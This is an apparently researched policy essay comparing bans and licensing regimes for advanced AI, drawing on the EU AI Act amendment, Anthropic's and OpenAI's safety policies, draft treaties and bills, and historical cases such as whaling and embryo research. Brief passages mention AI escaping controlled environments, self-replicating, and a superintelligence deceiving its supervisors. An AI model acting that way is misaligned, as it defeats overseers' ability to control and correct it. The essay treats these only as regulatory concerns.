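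Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners. This finding is compatible with the case for fast detection, which is about a different kind of information, namely whether rivals have kept their promises. Knowing that they have gives a team a reason to keep its own. A regulator should therefore publish whether companies have complied, but perhaps not how capable their unreleased models are.

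Neither strategy works well if one reckless team escapes it. Suppose the law holds licensed teams to a safety level of 0.9 and an outsider chooses 0. A licensed team wins only if its capability exceeds the outsider's by more than 0.9. Under a complete ban, no legal team competes, so the outsider wins whenever it finishes. This is the strongest reason to prefer licensing when officials can't find secret projects. A supporter of a ban could reply that the outsider would finish much later, because it would have fewer chips and no recent advances from legal laboratories to copy.

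### What happened to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and allows others on conditions, and European governments have already amended it under pressure to reduce the burden on business. Article 5 bans practices such as some kinds of social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Uses the Act calls high-risk, such as screening job applicants, are legal if the provider meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Providers can often assess their own compliance, so these requirements are weaker than a license, but they raise similar problems.

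The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, kept the original bans, added new ones and postponed the high-risk duties.

| Rule | Original starting date | Date in the adopted amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
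| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment attributes the delay mainly to practical problems. Technical standards and national authorities were late, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. The amendment does not give foreign competition as the reason, although it mentions enhancing competitiveness elsewhere. Licensing would require similar preparation. Companies can reasonably ask for more time if nobody has told them how to comply, so a government that doesn't want to enforce a rule can easily postpone it by preparing slowly.

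The delay also permanently exempts more products. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The delay therefore gives providers of hiring software 16 more months to qualify for this exemption. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and providers and users must comply by August 2030.

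The amendment even weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff learn about it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Recital 8, part of the amendment's explanatory text, gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason.

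Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position*, reported that EU countries, by contrast, added the nudifier ban at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the amendment. Governments therefore added a prohibition in the same law that relaxed the duties, which is some evidence for Schelling's view that people defend a clear line more readily than a standard.

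However, the new ban is less absolute than its name suggests. It covers systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers other systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images only if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A general image generator with good filters therefore remains legal, and the European Union counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. That is close to a safety standard, and officials could let it weaken in the same way. The ban also leaves companies free to develop the underlying ability, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to stop development.

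Money may explain the difference between the two kinds of rule as well as clarity does. Few respectable companies earn much from nudifier apps, while the high-risk duties affect employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe. Superintelligence would be worth far more to its developers than either kind of system, so a ban on it would probably face at least as much pressure as the duties did. The prohibitions have also had little time to fail, because penalties for breaking them began only in August 2025.

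### What happened to the companies' own rules

AI companies have also written rules for themselves, and some of these let a company loosen its requirements when competitors are less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to release models with certain dangerous abilities until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the most dangerous level, Critical, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But if another developer released a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

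These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they let it lower its safeguards almost to that company's level. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 90, a rival's release at 40 could allow OpenAI to drop to 41. The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet over time, because the first unguarded model usually adds more danger than the second or third. But the clause doesn't start a race to the bottom by itself, because two companies that both followed it would each wait for the other to lower its safeguards first.

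Anthropic has changed its policy more. It published the policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind.

Some revisions made the policy stricter. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. But the same revision doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic argued that the dangers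 in question did not justify protection against such insiders. It may have been right, but a regulator should still be wary when a company narrows a standard just before having to meet it.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The new policy describes a collective action problem in which each developer loses by holding back alone, although everyone might gain if all of them did. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

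Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with similarly capable models have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies when several companies have similar capabilities and one of them is careless, which is when the race is most dangerous. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

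Many people had understood the old promise as binding. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying so on more than a dozen occasions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless from any laboratory. When a company relaxes such a rule, rivals will also be slower to believe the next promise, and in the two-player game a promise that nobody believes gives the other side no reason to hold back.

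Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nevertheless postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and to make the model follow human intentions and values more reliably. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have been reacting to other news, including rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but they evidently did not panic. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

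The delay shows that competition doesn't always push companies toward less safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes a "Race to the Top," in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, so its rivals copy those practices to keep up. This may well work for measures that recruits admire and require little sacrifice. Six weeks is a larger sacrifice, but it is only about a quarter of the six months that Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company would need to catch up. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

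However, he wants the law to require something close to what his company stopped promising to do alone. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his proposal to stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security." The proposal fits the two-player game, since a company that would lose by pausing alone may gain if a law makes its rivals pause too. It is harder to reconcile with the weak bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers in October.

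Companies could try to agree on a slowdown without a law. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. It said the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails on the day of the November announcement.

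But competition law makes such agreements risky. In September 2026 subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over what they called an illegal agreement to slow AI development, as AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. A statute would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying a legal ban or license terms rather than agreeing among themselves to offer customers less.

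### How often restraint has held

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas challenges the common assumption that nobody can stop a useful technology for long, and collects possible cases of delay and restraint. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of risk and cost. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, never got past the design stage.

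Maas warns that the historical record is selective. The weapons that governments built are well known, whereas a weapon they decided against may survive only in a footnote or a classified file. When historians do find one, they may conclude that it would never have worked and overlook other reasons for giving it up. Maas therefore thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens. This correction is reasonable, but selection also works in the other direction. A list compiled by looking for restraint can't show how often restraint fails, and some of the projects on it may really have been useless. Maas presents the cases as candidates that need more study.

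Nuclear weapons are a more informative case because historians have tried to count both the countries that built them and those that stopped. Maas cites estimates that between 31 and 38 countries pursued or considered them. Ten are generally thought to have built them, including South Africa, which later gave them up, so roughly 70% stopped before they had a bomb. Many of those that stopped had an ally that protected them or pressed them hard to stop, as the United States did with South Korea and Taiwan. The two leading rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, built tens of thousands of warheads. A race for superintelligence between the United States and China would resemble their situation more than South Korea's. Stopping 70% of projects would also not be enough if a single uncontrolled system could be catastrophic.

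Maas's cases also offer little evidence that formal bans cause restraint. Governments dropped death dust without a treaty, and they dropped other projects because of cost, infighting among officials or a change of priorities. Some governments did respond to treaties or moral concerns, so law can help, but it seems to help most when the technology is expensive and its benefits are doubtful. In the two-player game, this is when cheating has a small payoff.

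Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had uncertain rewards and had no profitable uses along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. AI has few of these advantages, since companies can sell every intermediate model and several of them are competing. Public opinion now favors restraint more than it did when Maas wrote, but a law would still have to reduce what a developer could gain by cheating, for instance by restricting the chips it would need.

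## Deciding which research stays legal

Compute thresholds weaken whenever a researcher finds a way to train a model with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty calls limits on large training runs "a solid start," but for this reason it proposes restricting some research as well. People who draft bans therefore end up deciding which experiments scientists may do, while those who draft licensing bills can mostly avoid the question because the bills regulate a model only when somebody trains it on a large scale or wants to release it.

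### Research clauses and exemptions

Section 7 of ControlAI's draft bill for Britain forbids work designed to make AI materially better at skills such as hacking, with no exception for research. A defendant could not argue that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes." So a university team that made a model better at hacking, in order to learn how to stop it, could face life imprisonment. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 is more lenient. It forbids developing a biological agent only if its type and quantity have no peaceful justification, so scientists can still grow anthrax to test a vaccine.

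Section 14's ban on automated AI research carries the same maximum sentence. The ban covers research that makes AI safer as well as research that makes it more powerful, though either would be legal if a person approved the plans before each stage.

Under section 13, the Home Secretary would also have to make developers filter their training data to remove material likely to improve the precursor skills. This can work, at least for biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology before training small language models. The models had still not learned it after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it to them, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering for hacking would probably remove more useful knowledge, because defenders learn from the same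 descriptions of software flaws as attackers do. The draft gives researchers a useful safeguard by requiring the Home Secretary to publish the reasons for thinking that the precautions restrict no more than necessary, and to review those reasons at least every six months.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research by subject. Article VIII covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training it on scattered computers that inspectors don't monitor, and better ways to design or make AI chips. An international body would classify each line of restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could do controlled research under monitoring, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

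The ban on publishing would be hard to enforce in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates the First Amendment. A law that kept a training algorithm secret would face the same First Amendment challenge, and many more people know how to train AI than knew how to design a hydrogen bomb.

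Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI researchers work and placing auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Tracking the companies' staff seems feasible, but tracking everyone who attends the conferences would mean watching a large part of an academic field.

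*Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a stricter version, with no exemption for specific applications. It restricts all research into forms of AI other than machine learning, so a logician working on automated reasoning would at least have to accept monitoring. The drafters want to stop developers from switching to a method the treaty doesn't cover, but they also restrict a lot of work nobody has shown to be dangerous.

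Licensing bills don't cover most research because it falls below their thresholds. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies above 10^26 operations, a level that LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes as aimed at frontier models rather than ordinary software. A university with a thousand good chips would need more than three years to reach it. According to Congress Docket, the bill also covers only people who make or modify a system for commerce, so it may exempt academics whatever the size of their models. But a court could decide that a free model used by businesses is part of commerce.

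Some laws explicitly exempt research. The EU AI Act excludes models that developers make and use solely for scientific research and development. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, exempted accredited universities doing academic research. A company that acquired all the rights to a university's model would still have had to comply. That condition is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid the law by paying a university to train its models.

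### Five projects under the proposed rules

The table applies these rules to five projects. "Licensed" means that somebody would have to approve the project first.

| Project | ControlAI's draft | Draft treaty | Sanders–Casar bill | Licensing and testing bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University interpretability study on an open model | Legal; not designed to improve a skill (section 7) | Legal below 10^22 operations (Article IV) | Unclear; ban on possessing systems with precursor characteristics | Legal |
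| Narrow protein-design model | Legal, with filtered data (section 13) | Legal if small, licensed above 10^22 operations, forbidden above 10^24 without a carve-out (Article IV) | Unclear; it might help to design biological weapons | Legal below the thresholds |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Legal if testers only use the model; probably forbidden if they train it (section 7) | Legal or licensed, depending on size (Article IV) | Unclear; the same ban on possession | Legal, and sometimes compulsory |
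| AI agents doing alignment research | Forbidden unless a person approves each stage (section 14) | Unclear (Articles IV and VIII) | Forbidden if the agents can greatly accelerate AI research | Legal, but officials could restrict it under the SAFE draft |
| More efficient training algorithm | Unclear (section 7) | Controlled or prohibited if the saving is dramatic (Article VIII) | Probably legal | Legal |

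Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out how it produces its answers. This is among the least harmful kinds of AI research, and the two drafts that cover research in the most detail would both allow it. The Sanders–Casar bill might not, because its ban on possessing systems that can deceive humans could make it illegal for a university to keep a capable open model on its server. Prosecutors would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but the university's lawyers might still tell the researchers to delete the model.

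Protein models vary widely in how much computation they take to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, according to the research group Epoch AI, so anyone could train a similar model under the treaty. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, took 1.07 × 10^24. Article VIII encourages such research, but Article IV would forbid a training run of that size unless the international body granted one of its exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology. In the United States, Roll Call reported that Casar was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and that he said his bill would not pause all AI systems. But a model that can design a useful protein can probably also help design a toxin, so the bill's ban on precursors might cover it.

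To find out how well a model could hack, evaluators often train it further, since a criminal who stole it might do the same. In Britain, this training would be prohibited as work designed to improve a precursor skill. The prohibition also binds the government, so even the AI Security Institute might have to rely on the inspectors' power to "operate, test and interact with" a company's system, which doesn't explicitly include training it. Parliament could solve this by exempting approved evaluators who keep the trained model secure and delete it afterwards. The treaty handles evaluations better because its international body could authorize them even above the usual limits.

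Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is hard to separate from research that makes them more useful. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to the ordinary GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success. The treaty's research body could reasonably classify such a discovery either as a safety method or as a large saving in compute. It would also have to add the method to a list of approved techniques before anyone could use it in a training run above 10^22 operations.

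The oddest result concerns training algorithms. If a student found a way to cut the compute needed for a general-purpose model by two-thirds, the treaty might require the student to report the discovery and keep it secret, though it is debatable whether a saving equal to about a year of normal progress is "dramatic." The British draft lists efficiency as neither a skill nor an accelerant. A prosecutor could still argue that the student had recklessly facilitated superintelligence, but would have to show a substantial risk without the presumption that applies to the listed skills. So the student could probably publish a method that would help every secret developer, while a company that let AI agents work unsupervised on making models more honest would commit a serious crime. The Home Secretary could add efficiency research to the list of accelerants, but that would bring much of the work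 in a university computer science department under regulation.

All five projects are legal or mostly legal under the licensing bills. This is good for science, but it also means the bills would not stop the student's algorithm from making their thresholds obsolete.

### The case for well-scoped systems

Some critics of AGI think that researchers would lose little if they had to work on something else. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that engineers can test a system for safety only if they know what it is for. The makers of a translation program can specify the languages it should handle and measure its mistakes. Nobody can do this for a machine meant to do everything, because nobody can list all the situations in which it has to work. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

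They also object to the motives behind AGI. They trace the goal to movements including transhumanism and effective altruism, which they link to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that talk of saving humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for harm to people now. Their argument about testing does not depend on this history, since engineers could still be unable to write a specification for AGI even if the account of eugenics were wrong.

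Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues are more concerned with the quality of the science. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), they argue that people seem to agree about AGI only because they use the same term for different things, and that the term encourages poor experiments because nobody can say what result would count against a claim of progress. They add that it hides political choices about whom the technology should serve. They want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many different approaches and include more people in choosing them. Their advice is for the profession, and they don't propose a criminal law. A legislature could follow it by changing what it funds, but a treaty body that decided which approaches were legal might reduce the variety they want.

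Anthony Aguirre is concerned about losing control of AI, so he recommends what he calls tool AI, systems that people can use and direct without handing over their own judgment. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the worst risks come from combining high capability, high autonomy and great generality. He would make developers of systems with all three liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. If a system lacked one of the three, ordinary liability would apply, and a victim would have to show that the developer was at fault. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, so Aguirre would leave it to the rules that already apply to cars.

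The protein model would satisfy all these critics, at least if its developers handled the risk of toxins. They would disagree about a general chatbot that answers questions very well but takes no actions. Aguirre would treat it as a passive tool and regulate it more lightly than an agent, while Gebru and Torres would still object that nobody can test it properly. A legislator writing "well-scoped" into law would have to choose between these views, because a rule based on autonomy would permit many systems that a rule requiring a defined purpose would forbid.

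Useful general systems are also hard to separate from narrow ones. Google made Med-PaLM, which answers medical questions, by adapting a general language model, so a law that allowed only the medical product would have stopped the company from making it this way. It is even easier to turn a passive system into an agent. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, a short program that fed the model's answers back to it so that it could pursue a goal over many steps. Auto-GPT didn't work very well, but it turned a chatbot into an agent without any new training. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* had predicted the commercial pressure behind such changes. Customers will usually prefer an agent because it saves them the trouble of carrying out each step.

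This objection is stronger against a ban than against licensing. A licensing regulator that wrongly classifies a chatbot as a passive tool can change the license conditions once somebody turns the chatbot into an agent. Under a ban, a criminal court would have to decide whether the original developer had broken the law. Whether research is well-scoped is therefore a good criterion for granting public funding and lighter licensing conditions, but a poor one for defining a crime.

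### Stopping too much or too little

Researchers avoid permitted work when they can't tell whether it is legal, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A broad exemption reduces this problem but gives others a way to continue forbidden work under another name. American rules on dangerous viruses have caused both problems at different times.

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but officials later let 10 resume. Some of the exempted scientists were adapting the MERS virus to mice so they could test treatments on them, because ordinary mice don't catch it. The rule covered this work because it made a virus more dangerous to mice, though hardly anyone had meant to stop it.

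In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review, which is much like licensing. Funding agencies would refer a proposal to an expert panel if they could reasonably expect the work to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Few scientists may have wanted to do such work, but the agencies also had wide discretion over what to refer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, did not refer a grant to EcoHealth Alliance for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. In one of the grant's experiments, mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The NIH also said that the viruses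 in the experiment were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025. His order covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could produce one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to treatment, with significant consequences for society. It gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they missed the deadline. Meanwhile, *Nature* reported that the NIH had asked scientists to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis bacteria often become drug-resistant naturally, and researchers study resistant strains to find out how to treat them.

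These rules were hard to write because they defined research by what it might produce, which scientists often can't know until they have done it. AI researchers have the same difficulty, so a law should let them get a quick, binding answer on whether a project is legal before they start it. The treaty's research body would at least answer questions about what is allowed. ControlAI's draft has no way to get clearance in advance, even though a mistake could lead to prison. The American virus rules, by contrast, mainly threatened the loss of federal money, so they did little about private laboratories that never received any.

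Whaling is the best-known case of a research exemption that became a loophole. The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1985–86 season, but the 1946 whaling convention lets any member government permit its citizens to kill whales for scientific research, on whatever conditions it thinks fit. The convention also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so the meat can be sold. Japan began a research program in the Antarctic in 1987 and started a larger one, JARPA II, in 2005.

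Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled against JARPA II in March 2014 by 12 votes to 4. The judges accepted that the program could broadly be called scientific research. But they also asked whether its design and scale were reasonable for its stated aims, and refused to leave the answer to the Japanese government. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year but had not properly explained why it needed so many, or whether it could learn the same things without killing them. The program had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005, yet Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. Those papers used data from nine whales in total and did not concern the program's main objectives.

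Japan canceled the program, but in 2015 it began a new one with a quota of 333 minke whales a year. It also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. In 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The judgment reduced the catch but did not close the loophole, because the government that wanted the whaling to continue could still issue the permits.

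AI companies could exploit a research exemption more easily, since nearly everything they do is research. The court's test would help, because a company that asked to train a model with 10^27 operations to study deception would have to explain why 10^25 was not enough. Legislators could also forbid the company to sell the model or build products with it, whereas the whalers could sell the meat. Somebody other than the company's own government should decide on the largest exemptions. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto such an exemption. This is a strong protection as long as they distrust each other, but they could also agree to approve each other's projects.

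### Whether safety research could advance far enough

Even a well-designed exemption may not let researchers learn enough to end a ban. In explaining the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban only after alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They think this could take decades. Dean Ball objects that nobody can reach that consensus without building at least part of a superintelligent system.

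Researchers have a lot to do before that becomes the main obstacle. Developers still can't reliably stop people from getting past the safeguards of existing models, and Scher and colleagues reasonably treat this as an easier problem than controlling a superintelligence. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Researchers could keep studying those models under the treaty, as long as any further training stayed below 10^23 operations.

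Researchers can also use existing models to study how people might supervise a superintelligence. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model can train a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on error-filled labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, and much better than its supervisor. It did much worse at predicting which answers people would prefer, which is closer to what alignment needs. GPT-4 also had no reason to deceive its supervisor, but a superintelligence might. Experiments like this can show that a method fails, but success is weaker evidence because a superintelligence may behave differently.

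AI agents could speed up alignment research, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Early agents may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on them. These are good reasons to check the agents' work, but weaker reasons to forbid agents no more capable than today's from doing alignment research at all, as ControlAI's draft would in most cases. If agents made each safety researcher twice as productive, research that would have taken 20 years could take 10, and the ban would have to last through half as many elections.

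Whether a ban could end also affects who pays for safety research. Companies that expect a ban to end once somebody proves their systems safe have a reason to fund safety work, but also to exaggerate the results. A permanent ban would remove both motives. Governments could fund researchers instead, as the United States and its partners did from 1994, when they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. If a fifth of the 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies moved to safety research, the field would gain 1,000 experienced people.

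Even so, methods that work on small models would eventually need testing on larger ones. A government could raise the limit gradually, as with Aguirre's adjustable cap. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 operations in threefold increases would take seven steps, or 14 years at two years a step. But this would work only if training algorithms stayed about the same. If their efficiency kept tripling each year, it would grow ninefold between steps, and each new generation of models would have the equivalent of 27 times as much compute as the one before. Safety researchers would then have to predict the behavior of models much further beyond those they had studied. That is a stronger reason to restrict efficiency research than any the British draft gives for restricting safety research.

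## Combining a ban with a license

A legislature can ban the most dangerous AI systems for everyone, license the next most capable ones and leave the rest alone. Several of the more detailed proposals take this approach, and British law has regulated human embryo research this way since 1991.

### Three layers in one law

ControlAI now campaigns for a ban, but in 2024 it wanted both a ban and licensing. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, aimed to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would keep rivalry between countries from wrecking the agreement, while scientists worked out how to build powerful AI that people could control. Within each country, according to ControlAI's briefing for American legislators, a regulator would prohibit some abilities outright, including unauthorized replication, breaking out of a controlled environment and autonomous self-improvement.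 It would also issue three kinds of license for models above certain compute thresholds, starting with a license to train one. A version for other countries proposed using the AI safety institutes that governments had recently opened as regulators. ControlAI's 2026 British draft kept the prohibitions but dropped the licenses.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, separates developments that governments must prevent, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from systems they must manage, including the general AI already on sale. A prohibition needs a clear definition and practical enforcement, and it usually has to be international. Managing systems involves many gray areas, so it depends more on strong institutions. Aguirre would rely mainly on his cap of 10^27 operations for prevention. Below the cap, he would have tiers of license, from simple notification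 at the bottom to quantitative guarantees of safety, security and control before anyone develops the strongest systems. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from a Cambridge research program, would similarly make training a very high-risk model a serious crime and require permission to develop a high-risk one.

Sanders and Casar would start the ban on superintelligence and the pause on advanced AI at the same time, and later replace only the pause with charters. A system with a precursor characteristic would be illegal whatever its size, so a small model that was good at deception could be banned while a much larger one qualified for approval.

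Aguirre would also pause first, because he expects regulation to take time. The appendices to his essay, which begin with *Compute accounting technical details*, propose that the US government first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap, then set up oversight and licensing. The government would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not join. Sanders and Casar's pause has no such condition.

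### Thirty-five years of licensing embryo research

In 1984 a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that Britain allow research on human embryos under license, but only for the first 14 days. Parliament adopted this recommendation in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which created a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The Act was the first comprehensive national policy on the use of human embryos, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

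Section 3 of the Act contains both a licensing requirement and a ban. Nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a license. The section also lists what "a licence cannot authorise," including keeping an embryo for more than 14 days or placing one in an animal. The HFEA can't waive these prohibitions.

The penalties follow the same division. Under section 41 of the Act, someone who does what no license could authorize faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum is two years for doing licensable work without a license, or for knowingly or recklessly giving false information to get one. License holders have a defense if they took all reasonable steps to avoid the offense. In England and Wales, prosecutions require the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

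The limit falls at about the time the embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. Warnock admitted that the exact number was somewhat arbitrary, but she wanted a number because "everyone can count up to 14," as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*.

The Act's ban on cloning was much less successful. Parliament had forbidden scientists to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell. But the technique that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 put the nucleus into an egg instead, so the ban did not cover it, as BioNews' *Never mind the law on cloning* explains. At first this seemed not to matter much, since the HFEA could refuse any application to clone a baby. Then the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, went to court, and on 15 November 2001 the High Court declared that the Act did not regulate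 embryos created without fertilization, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2002). Cloning therefore no longer needed a license, and the HFEA could not prevent it by refusing one. As Klotzko wrote in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain*, the ruling had removed both the basis for allowing cloning research and the mechanism for prohibiting cloned babies.

Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning in under three weeks. BioNews' *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law* reported that the Court of Appeal restored the HFEA's authority over cloned embryos in January 2002, relying on the spirit of the law. The House of Lords agreed in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), where Lord Steyn explained that courts generally treat an Act as "always speaking" and can apply it to present conditions.

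The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* took a better approach by replacing the clause about nuclei with a ban on placing any embryo in a woman except a permitted one, which broadly means one made from an ordinary egg and sperm. A new way of making a baby is now illegal until Parliament allows it, so drafters no longer have to predict the technique. Parliament also moved the start of the 14-day limit to the day when the process of creating the embryo began, since cloning involves no mixing of egg and sperm. A further amendment to the 1990 Act lets ministers widen the definition of an embryo as science develops.

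| Rule | Original position | Position in December 2026 | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit on research | 14 days | 14 days | Nobody, though the HFEA wants 28 |
| Human embryos in animals | Forbidden | Forbidden | Nobody |
| Purposes of research | Five, mostly to do with fertility and inherited disease | Also other serious diseases | Parliament, in 2001 and 2008 |
| Cloned babies | Forbidden by a clause that missed the later method | Forbidden by a list of permitted embryos | Judges and Parliament, between 2001 and 2008 |
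| Babies from eggs with donated mitochondria | Forbidden by the 2008 list | Legal with the HFEA's approval | Parliament, in 2015 |

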